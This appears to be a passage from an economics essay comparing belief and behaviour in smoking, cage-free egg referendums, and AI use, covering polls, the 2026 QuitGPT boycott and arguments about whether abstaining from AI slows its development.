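Information about smoking changed people's beliefs faster than their habits. In 1958, 44% of Americans told Gallup that smoking caused cancer, and ten years later 78% did. Doctors, who saw the evidence most directly, responded far more than other people. Between 1974 and the early 1990s, smoking fell from 19% to 3% among American doctors, but only from 32% to 18% among registered nurses, according to David Nelson and colleagues (1994). Both groups paid the same cigarette taxes and knew that smoking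 was harmful. But doctors had higher incomes and came from different backgrounds, so we can't attribute the whole difference to what they knew.

Price has a more predictable effect. Most estimates suggest that a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes reduces sales by about 4%, because some people quit or never start and others smoke less. The response grows over time, since a person who smokes less this year has a weaker habit next year. Gary Becker, Michael Grossman and Kevin Murphy (1994) estimated that a permanent 10% rise would cut sales by about 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run.

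Between 1965 and 2019, the price of a pack of cigarettes roughly tripled after inflation, partly because of taxes and legal settlements. If sales respond to price in the same proportion throughout, that increase should cut them in the short run to 3^(−0.4), or 64%, of their old level, from about 4,260 cigarettes per adult a year to 2,740. The long-run response would cut them to about 1,870. Actual sales in 2019 were about 800, so higher prices explain a large part of the decline, but a substantial part had other causes.

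Advertising limits had mixed results. From 1967 American broadcasters had to give free time to anti-smoking messages, roughly one for every three cigarette commercials. Sales per adult fell by 7% between 1966 and 1970. Congress then banned cigarette commercials from radio and television from January 1971. Most of the free anti-smoking messages disappeared with them, and by 1973 sales per adult had risen by 4%. Cigarette companies had also moved their advertising money to magazines, billboards and sponsorship. Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka (2000) compared 22 rich countries and found that partial bans had little effect on consumption, while bans on nearly all forms of advertising lowered it by around 6%.

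Bans on smoking at work have a larger effect on the people they cover. Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz (2002) reviewed 26 studies and found that smoke-free workplaces reduced the share of employees who smoked by 3.8 percentage points. Employees who kept smoking had about three fewer cigarettes a day. Some of the drop in smokers could be due to non-smokers choosing smoke-free employers, but William Evans, Matthew Farrelly and Edward Montgomery (1999) tried to allow for that and still found a drop of about 5 points. Legislators could justify these laws as protection for other workers, without having to argue that adults should not harm themselves.

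Adding these estimates together would be a mistake. States where smoking is unpopular tend to pass both high taxes and strict bans, and a smoker who has already quit because of the tax can't also quit because of the ban. The information also made the laws possible, since few voters would have supported a heavy tax on a product they thought was safe.

### Addiction and doubt

In a 2022 national survey, about 68% of smokers said they wanted to stop and 53% had tried in the past year, but only about 9% had recently succeeded. If someone buys cigarettes while trying to quit, that is poor evidence that she has weighed the risk and accepted it. Nearly nine in ten daily smokers also tried their first cigarette before they were 18, when lung cancer seems far away.

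After 1950, cigarette companies worked to make the danger seem uncertain. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, questioning the evidence and promising to pay for research. Brown & Williamson, a tobacco company, wrote in a 1969 internal memo that "doubt is our product". In 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, although Brown & Williamson's lawyer had called it "an addictive drug" in 1963. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the major companies had deceived the public for decades.

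Cigarette companies also sold worried smokers filter and "light" cigarettes, which did little or nothing to reduce the risk because smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply or smoking more. Filter cigarettes rose from less than 1% of American sales in 1950 to about half in 1960, and many people later switched to "light" brands. From 1952 to 1956, Kent cigarettes had asbestos in their filters.

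Nobody can say precisely how many years this campaign added to the decline. The CFC producers also questioned the science and warned of lost jobs, but their customers could avoid the risk without deciding who was right. Someone who was unsure about ozone could buy a roll-on just in case, whereas quitting smoking meant going through withdrawal, which gave smokers who were unsure about cancer a strong reason to believe the reassurances.

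### Why spray cans changed faster

CFC releases from American spray cans fell by about 40% in the four years before the federal ban. Starting in 1965, the smoking rate took about 25 years to fall by the same proportion, even though taxes and restrictions helped reduce it.

If people mainly responded to harm they would suffer themselves, smoking should have fallen faster than purchases of spray cans. The Surgeon General's 2014 report estimated that smoking killed 480,000 Americans a year, about 439,000 of them smokers and 41,000 people who had breathed others' smoke. Almost all the damage from a can of spray deodorant fell on strangers, many not yet born. Homes and cars also carry risks for their buyers, who responded to them unevenly.

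Quitting cigarettes was harder than giving up CFC sprays. Someone who gave up CFC sprays had to pick a different package every month or two, and usually paid less for it. A pack-a-day smoker had to resist 20 times a day, and for many years had nothing to replace the nicotine. American doctors couldn't prescribe nicotine gum until 1984. E-cigarettes, which arrived in the US around 2007, are a closer substitute, and in trials they helped more people quit than gum or patches did. However, smoking had already been declining for four decades by then, and some of the people who use e-cigarettes never smoked.

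Governments could also ban CFCs more easily than cigarettes. Companies could fill the same cans with another gas, so a ban cost most buyers almost nothing. A ban on cigarettes would take the product away from about 26 million American adults, many of them addicted, and would encourage smuggling. Legislators instead raised cigarette taxes and restricted where people could smoke. Some smokers may have welcomed the taxes. Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan (2005) found that people who were likely to smoke reported being happier after American states and Canadian provinces raised cigarette taxes, which makes sense if they had wanted to quit and the higher price helped.

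## Cage-free eggs: why people vote for what they do not buy

Some smokers seem to welcome a tax on their own cigarettes, but they rarely get to vote on one. Egg buyers in California and Massachusetts have voted directly on a product that most of them were buying, so we can compare how the same public shopped and voted. This isn't a case of long-term risk, because the harm falls on hens and happens before the eggs reach the shop.

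### Three votes

In November 2008 Californians voted on Proposition 2, which required farmers to give hens, pregnant pigs and veal calves enough room to turn around and stretch their limbs. It passed with 63.5% of the vote, according to *Standards for Confining Farm Animals* (2008). At the time, only 5% to 10% of the eggs Californians bought were cage-free, as the economist Jayson Lusk notes in *Why don't people vote like they shop?*

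In 2016 Massachusetts passed a similar measure, which also banned the sale of eggs that did not meet the standard. It won 77.6% of the vote, according to Wikipedia's *2016 Massachusetts Question 3*. In 2018 California went further with Proposition 12, which required all eggs sold in the state to be cage-free from 2022.

The two main estimates of the cage-free share in California in 2018 differ, although both use supermarket scanner data. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) puts it at 15%, and *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare* (Woolley, 2026) puts it at 25%.

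| Vote | Voted yes | Cage-free share at the time |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 | 63.5% | 5% to 10% of eggs bought in the state |
| Massachusetts, 2016 | 77.6% | Roughly an eighth of hens nationally |
| California, 2018 | 62.7% | 15% to 25% of eggs sold in the state |

The two columns aren't exactly comparable, but that can't explain a difference of around 40 points or more. All three ballot measures also covered pigs and calves, so some people may have voted yes for their sake. Proposition 2 did not mention cages, and regulators at first let farmers comply by using larger ones.

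Proposition 2 took effect in 2015, and Vukina and colleagues cite one estimate that it raised egg prices by about 22% between 2014 and 2016. In 2018, a stricter law won almost the same share of the vote. Some voters may not have connected the higher prices with the earlier vote, but the result makes it harder to argue that they had simply overlooked the cost.

Votes and purchases also differ on issues other than animal welfare. In 1976, Michigan voters approved compulsory deposits on drink containers by 64% to 36%, when returnable containers made up less than 15% of beer purchases and less than 25% of soft drink purchases.

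### Cookies and ballots

State totals can't show how any one person shopped and voted. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, recorded both choices for each participant, using real food and real money. Lusk describes the procedure in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* Participants could buy a cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. Each group then voted on whether to ban the caged-egg cookie for all its members. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options.

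In the basic version of the experiment, about 80% of people who had just chosen the caged-egg cookie voted to ban it. Depending on the version, between 22% and 43% of those who had bought a cookie before the ban bought none afterwards. Egg farmers worry about losing sales in the same way, but people can give up a cookie more easily than eggs. Woolley uses an official estimate that a 10% rise in the price of eggs reduces purchases by only 1.4%.

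*I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money* (Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk, 2019) found a smaller gap in a survey of more than 3,500 people. Respondents imagined they could donate to a cause, support government action on it, or do both. Most chose both, and close to 20% would vote for a law but not donate. Nobody had to pay, so some who promised a donation might not have made one, and the true gap could be larger.

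### Whether voters and shoppers are different people

In *The private provision of animal‐friendly eggs and pork*, Norwood (2012) suggested that the people who vote in referendums may differ from those who shop for groceries. The 2018 totals are consistent with this. About 7.6 million people voted yes, roughly a quarter of California's adults. If a quarter of adults were buying cage-free eggs, they could have cast all of those votes.

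The 2008 totals show that many people voted for Proposition 2 but bought caged eggs. The measure received 8.2 million yes votes in a state with about 27 million adults. If 10% of adults bought cage-free eggs, that was 2.7 million people. Even if all of them voted yes, the other 5.5 million yes votes came from people who bought caged eggs or no eggs, and Woolley estimates that only about 3% of Californians never buy eggs. The cookie experiment supports the same conclusion, since it compared each person's vote with that person's own purchase.

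### Whether buyers know what they are buying

American egg cartons don't have to say that the hens lived in cages, so a shopper who sees a picture of a barn may think she is already buying what she votes for. Paul and colleagues tested whether this confusion explains the gap between votes and purchases by telling some participants clearly which cookies contained which eggs. They found some support for this explanation, but even with clear information, the share of participants who voted for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the cage-free cookie's share of purchases.

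### One hen or 34 million

Free riding can explain why an informed person would buy caged eggs and vote to ban them, as with the $100 and $130 products. The average Californian eats about 300 eggs (25 dozen) a year, roughly what one hen lays. Vukina and colleagues found that cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more per dozen in 2018, so a person who switched would pay about $34 more a year to keep one hen out of a cage. If a law made everyone switch, she would pay the same extra $34, but about 34 million hens would leave their cages. The ban would be worth $34 to her even if she valued each hen's release at only a millionth of a dollar, whereas to switch on her own she would have to value one hen's release at $34.

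Woolley estimated how much voters valued this wider effect by comparing votes in about 19,000 precincts with local egg prices. The median voter valued Proposition 12 at about $20 a year, of which $17 was for the change in how farmers generally keep hens. Voters do seem to have considered the price, because they were less likely to vote yes where the law would cost them more, once he accounted for the fact that people who like premium food may both face higher prices and support the law. But the $17 is the part of the value implied by the votes that purchases can't explain, so it could include the satisfaction of voting for a good cause as well as concern for hens.

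Vukina and colleagues also favour free riding as the explanation. They found that the gap between votes and purchases was wider where cage-free eggs cost more, as their model predicts. The effect was small, about one percentage point for a typical price difference between precincts. This pattern is also weak evidence for free riding in particular, because a higher price discourages people from buying cage-free eggs whatever their reason for voting yes.

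One result of the cookie experiment counts against this explanation. Some participants voted in groups of about five and others in groups of about fifty. A ban affects ten times as many cookies in the larger group, so people who care about hens should be more willing to support it there. But the gap between voting and buying was wider in the small groups.

However, a group of five may be large enough to produce most of the gap. Suppose the cage-free cookie costs 50 cents more, and a participant would pay 15 cents to prevent each caged-egg cookie from being eaten, whether by her or by someone else. She won't pay 50 cents to avoid eating one herself. But if all five members would otherwise buy the caged-egg cookie, a ban is worth 75 cents to her, so she votes yes. She would also vote yes in a group of fifty, so the larger group would change the votes only of people who care much less than she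 does. This could explain why a larger group didn't widen the gap much, but not why the gap shrank.

The same result counts against another theory, that people vote generously because a single vote rarely decides anything. If everyone else is equally likely to vote either way, one vote decides the result 38% of the time in a group of five, but only 11% of the time in a group of 51. If the theory were right, people should have voted more carefully in the small groups, which would have narrowed the gap there.

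AAEA's *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is* reports that when Norwood and colleagues asked people why they would support a law but not donate, most of the answers suggested that they wanted somebody else to pay, which is clearly free riding. Other people were not clearly free riding, because they thought that the government would do a better job than charities or that taxes were a more practical way to raise the money.

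### Citizens and consumers

The philosopher Mark Sagoff gave a different explanation in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988). He argued that people pursue their own wants as consumers, but as citizens they judge what is right for the community. His students mostly opposed Disney's plan to build a ski resort in a Californian wilderness, although many said they would visit the resort if it opened. On this view, a student can consistently vote against the resort and ski there, and an economist who adds up what people would pay measures only their wants as consumers.

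Paul and colleagues were left with a similar explanation after their others failed to account for the gap. That is weak support, because ruling out other explanations does not test the one that remains.

An experiment summarised by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute comes closer to testing it. Participants could vote to redistribute money to the poorer members of their group, or give money individually. They were more likely to vote for redistribution than to give when their gift would be split among all the poor members or go to one picked at random. But when the gift went to a partner matched with them, they were as likely to give as to vote for redistribution. If voting itself made people more public-spirited, the difference should have remained. The difference seems to depend instead on whether people can see what their own contribution does and whether others could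 make it in their place.

Swedish surveys give mixed evidence on free riding. Vukina and colleagues cite one by Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues (2007), which found that people were no keener to ban genetically modified food than to avoid it themselves. Free riding can explain this if people feared for their own health, because anyone who avoids the food gets the health benefit without a ban. But a similar Swedish survey about caged hens also found no significant difference, although free riding should have produced one.

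Shopping may still put people in a different frame of mind from giving. People who make a gift in an experiment know they are making a moral choice, but shoppers comparing egg prices may not think about hens at all. *The Transition to Cage-Free Eggs* (Caputo, Lusk and colleagues, 2023) found that 55% of consumers choose eggs mainly by price. Andrade's studies of everyday shopping also found that most people did not consider the environment. A ballot paper that describes the cages makes them hard to ignore. People may therefore pay more attention to hens when they vote than when they shop, without having a different set of values for each.

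### Whether one carton makes a difference

A shopper may also think her own purchase changes nothing, since no farmer will keep fewer hens if she leaves one carton on the shelf. The usual reply, which Peter Singer made about chickens in 1980, is that a small chance of a large effect can matter as much as a small effect that is certain.

Suppose a supermarket chain orders caged eggs in lots of 1,000 cartons, and cancels one lot each time weekly sales fall by 1,000 cartons. If 1,000 customers each stop buying a carton a week, only one of them causes the chain to cancel a lot. A customer who doesn't know how close sales are to the next cancellation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that one. Her expected effect is 1/1,000 × 1,000 cartons, or one carton, the same as if the chain ordered each carton separately.

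Mark Budolfson (2019) objected that real supply chains have slack. Shops throw away unsold food, and a manager can't distinguish one lost customer from normal variation in sales. If the chain cuts its order only after a large fall in sales, and the shopper has reason to think sales are far from that point, her chance of triggering a cut may be more like 1 in 100,000. Her expected effect would then be one-hundredth of a carton.

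But slack usually delays a cut in orders rather than preventing it. If 100,000 customers who each bought a carton a week give up caged eggs for good, the chain won't keep ordering eggs it can't sell. Suppose it eventually orders 90,000 fewer cartons a week. That is an average of 0.9 cartons per customer, so if most customers had almost no effect, a few must have had a very large one. Budolfson is right about a shopper who knows that sales are far from the point that triggers a smaller order, but most shoppers don't know how close sales are to that point, and they should expect their effect to be close to the average.

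That average depends on how the market responds. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), Norwood and Lusk estimated that production falls by about 0.91 eggs for each egg a person gives up, compared with about 0.68 pounds for each pound of beef. The figure is higher for eggs because few other people eat more eggs when the price falls slightly. By this estimate, a Californian who gives up caged eggs for a year spares about nine-tenths of a hen.

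The belief that one purchase changes nothing is therefore mostly wrong, and most consumers in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues did not hold it. Correcting it would not remove the reason to free ride, because paying $34 to help nine-tenths of a hen is still a far worse bargain than paying $34 to help 34 million hens. The same doubt applies to voting. Proposition 12 passed by about three million votes, so no single yes vote changed the result, but voting yes cost nothing at the checkout.

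### Willing to act, but inactive

People who won't change what they buy do not necessarily take political action instead. *The attitude-behavior gap on climate action* (George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, 2024) reports six surveys of 6,190 American adults in total, conducted with Yale between 2021 and 2023. Respondents were asked what they would do about global warming if someone they liked and respected asked them to, and what they had done in the past year.

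| Action on global warming | Definitely or probably would | Had done in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | 51% | 16% |
| Donate to an organisation | 31% | 13% |
| Volunteer | 29% | 6% |
| Contact a government official | 28% | 8% |

About 30% of respondents said they would definitely do at least one of these things, but half of that group had done none of them. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since many people had probably never been asked. In related research, the most common reason registered voters gave for not contacting officials was that nobody had asked them to. But people can also free ride on others' petitions and phone calls, just as they can on others' purchases.

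A referendum avoids much of this problem by putting the question to people who have already turned up to vote. In 2018 about 95% of Californians who voted for a governor also voted on Proposition 12. But voters could pass the ban only because a much smaller number of people had worked to get it onto the ballot, which took more than 365,000 valid signatures and a campaign led by the Humane Society.

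### Egg laws in 2026

The Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12 in 2023 by five votes to four. Triumph Foods, a pork company, is still challenging the law, although a court has dismissed most of its claims (Neeley, 2026, *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling*).

The federal government has also sued California and Michigan over their egg laws. In October 2026 a federal judge dismissed the Michigan case because the government had no standing to sue, but did not decide whether the state's law conflicts with the federal egg inspection law (Arney, 2026, *Federal judge dismisses Department of Justice lawsuit over Michigan’s cage-free egg law*). A judge in California let the government's case go ahead, but allowed the state to appeal immediately on standing (Law360, *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*).

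In November 2026, a judge struck down the cage-free egg rule issued by Arizona's agriculture department, rejecting the department's claim to broad regulatory authority (Fischer, 2026, *Judge axes Arizona's cage-free egg rule*).

All eggs produced in Michigan are now cage-free, according to an industry group quoted in *Trump administration’s challenge to Michigan cage-free law dismissed* (Heslip, 2026). Nationally, cage-free and other specialty eggs made up only 3.8% of the market in January 2010, according to Bovay and Sumner (2013). More than 40% of American hens now live outside cages, largely because of state laws and promises by supermarkets and restaurant chains to stop buying eggs from caged hens. In 2023 Caputo and colleagues found that 56% of shoppers did not know whether their own grocery store had made such a promise.

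## AI services: what users fear, what they buy and what boycotts have done

Polls on AI show a pattern like the vote-buy gap for eggs. Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, yet about half of them use it. But unlike eggs, AI is often free, and many people get it inside other software without choosing it.

### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five national surveys from 2026, all of which recruited people at random. In every survey, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one, but the size of the gap depended on which answers people could choose. When Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good. Gallup also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of both, and 52% chose that, while 39% chose harm and 9%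 chose good (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026).

Americans' concern about AI rose early and then levelled off. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the share who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, and was still 52% in June 2026. Over roughly the three years that concern stayed level, the share of adults who had used ChatGPT grew from 18% to 44%.

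Many Americans also say they worry that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In September 2026, 38% were very concerned about this and another 35% were somewhat concerned, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some respondents may have given the idea little thought before, because the question itself raised it and the poll came soon after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

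Support for regulation is broader still. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the poll on the pace of AI development reported by Labow, about eight in ten adults, in similar shares across both parties, wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. But fewer people treat AI as urgent. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 21% of Americans in October named AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. That was three times the share in December 2025, but 61% named inflation and the cost of living.

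### Worried people who use AI anyway

To find out whether worried people avoid AI, pollsters have to ask the same people whether they worry about it and whether they use it. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 70% of respondents were concerned about the growing use of AI and 77% used it. At least 47% must therefore have been both concerned and users, even if all the non-users were concerned.

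Similarly, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in May 2026 that 65% of adults surveyed had used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in the past week. In the same survey, 64% agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, so at least 29% both used a model and agreed. This concern about purpose is close to the fear in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people lose influence as AI takes over what they do. Among users, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on the answers.

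People who are more worried about AI tend to use it less. In Navigator's October survey, 40% of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI and 26% were more anxious than hopeful. Among people who used it rarely or never, 11% were more hopeful and 58% were more anxious. Worry may keep some people from using AI, or people who find it useful may grow less anxious about it. A single poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

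Hope did not make frequent users much less keen on regulation. Among them, 62% wanted more of it, compared with 66% of all adults. At least 36% of frequent users wanted more regulation without being mainly anxious, since only 26% were mainly anxious.

Young adults' use of AI is the hardest to explain by attitudes alone. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Yet people under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. Some of them may be like the students who wished TikTok did not exist but would not quit by themselves. A student whose classmates use AI to write faster is at a disadvantage if she doesn't, whatever she thinks of the technology.

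Few of the people who don't use chatbots seem to be boycotting them. For the Pew report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked non-users about five possible reasons. Six in ten said a lack of interest was a major reason, and concerns about privacy and accuracy came next. The list did not include long-term risks to society, so we can't tell how many people would have chosen that. People who aren't interested in chatbots give up nothing by avoiding them, so we can learn little from them about whether worried users would quit.

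These polls also don't measure what users would pay for a safer model. The only downside in Quinnipiac's question about standards was slower development, which many respondents may have seen as a benefit. A test like the German supermarket's would offer users two versions of a chatbot that differed only in price and in how thoroughly outside experts had checked the model. It would also have to vary the amount of checking, to show whether users were paying for safety or only to feel good about their choice. Even then, a user who wanted protection from scams or wrong medical advice might pay for the safer version without caring about society in 20 years.

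### Free and paid use

Most people who use AI pay nothing for it. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults for the research group Epoch AI from 3 to 6 March 2026, and asked which services they had used in the past week and who paid for any subscription:

| Service | Used in the past week | Pay for it themselves | Employer or school pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31% | 4% | 3% |
| Google Gemini | 21% | 3% | 3% |
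| Microsoft Copilot | 11% | 5% | 10% |
| Grok | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The Copilot figures include people who get it as part of Microsoft 365, so some of them were probably paying mainly for Word and Excel. Bank records give a lower estimate of paid use. About 3% of US households paid for any AI service in February 2026, according to Bank of America Institute figures reported by Michigan Public (2026), and the number of paying households had grown by about 10% in a year.

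These low figures are not evidence of a protest. One subscriber, who pays $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini together, told Michigan Public that free AI was good enough for most people. In the Ipsos survey, 62% of users said that even on their busiest day of the past week they had used AI for only one or two quick tasks.

The immediate financial effect of a boycott depends on how many of the people who leave were paying. A person who quits a free service takes away no subscription revenue and saves the company the cost of computing her answers. She still has some value to the company, because she might subscribe later or see advertisements, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in February 2026. Growing numbers of users also help a company raise money from investors.

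### QuitGPT

The largest test so far began in early 2026 as a protest against OpenAI's political connections. The organisers of QuitGPT asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee supporting President Trump, and that the immigration agency ICE was screening job applicants with a tool that used OpenAI's technology.

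A dispute over military uses of AI then brought the campaign many more supporters. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out the same uses, but critics doubted that the wording would.

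On 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to the app research company Sensor Tower. Downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13%, while downloads of Claude rose by 51%. People reacted within a day, far faster than consumers ever did with cigarettes or imported cars.

A 295% rise means that uninstalls nearly quadrupled, but it doesn't show how many people left. If, hypothetically, 20,000 people deleted the app on a normal day, the rise would bring that to 79,000, still a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a web browser.

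The organisers eventually claimed 2.5 million participants, including people who had signed up on the campaign's website or shared its messages as well as those who had cancelled. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users worldwide, so even if all the participants had been users who left for good, they would have made up only 0.28% of the total.

The possible loss of revenue was larger than that share suggests. OpenAI had reported more than 50 million paying subscribers and was taking in about $2 billion a month in March. If every participant had cancelled a $20-a-month plan, it would have lost up to 5% of its subscribers and $600 million a year, or 2.5% of its revenue. The true loss was probably much smaller, since most users don't pay.

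### What happened to the two companies

Claude gained users in the weeks after the protest. Epoch AI estimated from three survey waves in March and April 2026 that the share of US adults using Claude weekly went from 3.0% to 4.4% and then 4.3%. The overall increase of 1.3 percentage points is about 3.5 million people. Claude was the only service in the survey with a statistically significant rise.

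The statistical evidence for that trend is fairly weak. If use of a service were steady, Epoch AI's test would still find a trend about 5% of the time. The March questionnaire named ten services, so if use of all ten had been steady, the chance of finding at least one false trend would have been about 40%. Sensor Tower's download figures make it more likely that this rise was real. The first survey wave took place after the protest weekend, so some people may have switched before Epoch AI began measuring.

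Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its number of American users. In February the company said its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, and by early April the rate had passed $30 billion. If all 3.5 million new users had bought a $20 monthly plan, they would have added $840 million a year, or about 5% of that increase. Most of the growth came from businesses, many of which were buying Claude to write software. OpenAI was growing too, with no obvious financial damage from the boycott.

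The protest may have had more influence on the Pentagon agreement. A few days after OpenAI signed it, chief executive Sam Altman said the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. But some OpenAI employees also objected, and the company has good reason to listen to them because it competes for scarce researchers.

QuitGPT shared several advantages with the Canadian boycott of American goods. It had an obvious target and a sudden event that made people angry, and they could see others joining in. Switching was also easy, because Claude, Gemini and other chatbots do much the same things and have free versions. The participants' main grievances were a political donation, immigration enforcement, surveillance and weapons. The episode therefore shows that users will change chatbots when a company offends them, but not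 that they would give up chatbots over a risk that may take years to appear and that OpenAI's competitors also create.

### Calls to give up generative AI

Later campaigners asked for a larger sacrifice. An appeal in France in June 2026 and Gary Marcus's essay in September both called for a boycott of AI. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, had already suggested in his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley* that the public could use a boycott to demand better treatment of the artists and writers whose work companies use to train their models. He now wants a boycott only as a last resort, so his case depends partly on how likely governments are to restrain the companies without one.

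Boycotting all generative AI is harder than joining QuitGPT, whose biggest advantage was that people could switch to another chatbot and give up almost nothing. People who avoid every chatbot lose help with tasks such as writing emails. In Pew's survey, 30% of Americans said that chatbots help their productivity, and only 5% said that they hurt it. The effect of a general boycott is also harder to measure, because people who gradually use less AI don't produce the clear shift seen when people move from ChatGPT to Claude and one app loses users on the same weekend that the other gains them.

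### How much of the industry consumers can reach

Businesses provide a large and growing part of AI revenue. OpenAI said in March 2026 that businesses accounted for more than 40% of its sales, and Anthropic has said they account for about 80% of its sales. If consumers everywhere cut their spending on both companies by a tenth, OpenAI would lose about 6% of its revenue and Anthropic about 2%. Google, Microsoft and Meta are even less exposed to such a cut, because most of their money comes from advertising, software and cloud computing.

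Consumers can still influence businesses indirectly. A company may avoid a supplier that its customers or employees dislike, and workers can ask their employer to choose another. But an employee who gave up her own ChatGPT account may have to use Copilot at work. In the Ipsos survey, 44% of those who used AI for work used a service their employer paid for or provided, including 11% who also used a personal one.

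AI built into other products is even harder to avoid. Of the Ipsos respondents who had used Gemini in the past week, 47% had seen an AI-generated answer in Google's search results and 32% had used Gemini inside another Google product, such as Gmail. Of those who had used Meta AI, 55% had used it inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger. Pew found that 60% of Americans read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than the 49% who say they use chatbots. Search engines that show these summaries do so by default, so the number of people who use them is a poor guide to how many want them, just as the number of households on a default green tariff is a poor guide to how many want green power.

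People who do leave often switch to a competitor. If 100 subscribers drop a $20-a-month plan and 80 of them buy the same plan elsewhere, the first company loses $24,000 a year, but the industry loses only $4,800. Switching can reward a company for behaving better, as many who chose Claude in February presumably intended. But it may achieve little for someone who thinks the whole race to build more powerful AI is dangerous, because both companies may be frontier developers, which build the most capable models.

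A shortage of computing power can also weaken a boycott. If a company has a fixed number of chips this year and more customers than it can serve, other customers use whatever a boycotter gives up, as under a legal cap on output. In the Ipsos survey, 34% of AI users said that at least once or twice a month they had to wait before sending more messages. This may be a sign of rationing, although companies also set such limits to sell subscriptions. Lower demand would have more effect over several years, because companies could respond by building fewer new data centres.

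### Whether it helps to abstain

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to use it themselves. Some think customers should not pay for work they consider dangerous. Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI risk, cancelled his OpenAI subscription in June 2024 to protest the company's treatment of departing employees and what he saw as Altman's dishonesty. He said he held AI companies to a higher standard because they might gain unusual power. He was boycotting one company over its conduct, but his reason was closer to long-term risk than most of QuitGPT's complaints were.

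Supporters of abstaining can also point out that a small effect on a very large harm may be worth having. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's next model arrives one day later for each 1% of revenue it loses. A person who cancels a $240 yearly subscription removes about a hundred-millionth of OpenAI's revenue at its March rate, which delays the model by slightly less than a tenth of a second. If eight billion people each get that much more time to prepare, the total is about 22 years. She gains less than a tenth of a second herself, so she has the usual reason to free ride, but someone who cares about strangers might think the delay is worth giving up a $240 service.

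Delaying one company's model gives nobody more time if a competitor releases a similar one on the original date. The boycott then only changes which company is ahead. This is the main reason some worried people prefer to push for rules that bind every developer, and it is strongest when several companies are close together. A boycott that reduced spending on all of them could still slow AI development, but people would have to give up AI, not just switch companies.

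Opponents also argue that abstaining hurts the cause. If the people most concerned about AI refuse to use it, they may misjudge what it can do, and less concerned people will have the advantage of working faster. A safety researcher who uses AI to find flaws in other AI systems may reduce the risk by more than her subscription adds to it. Few ordinary users have that effect, since most use AI to look up information or edit text.

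Using AI may not teach people much about it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey that asked 5,154 Americans to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents. But daily users got 49% of the answers right, and the average for all respondents was 48%. The sample was not random, and a quiz can't measure the practical sense of a tool's strengths that comes from working with it. Still, someone who subscribes mainly to become a better-informed critic may learn more by reading about AI.

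People who use AI can still campaign to regulate it, just as many Californians who bought eggs from caged hens voted to ban those eggs. A boycott could make political action more likely if it brings people together and gives journalists something to report, or less likely if people who cancel a subscription feel they have done their part.

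## Whether climate change and offshoring are good guides to action on AI risk

Boycotts have barely dented the AI industry's revenue, so most people who want to restrain it look to governments. Some expect governments to act too late, and they cite climate change and offshoring as evidence. Their argument has five steps:

1. People keep buying useful, cheap products even when they believe the products add to a long-term harm.
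2. Governments can bind every buyer at once, but they took decades to limit emissions and did little about the China shock until most of the jobs had gone.
3. AI resembles those cases, because its users gain now while much of the harm may come later and fall on other people.
4. AI is changing faster than the climate or trade did, and it may weaken the means by which people restrain companies and governments.
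5. Governments will therefore probably act too late on AI.

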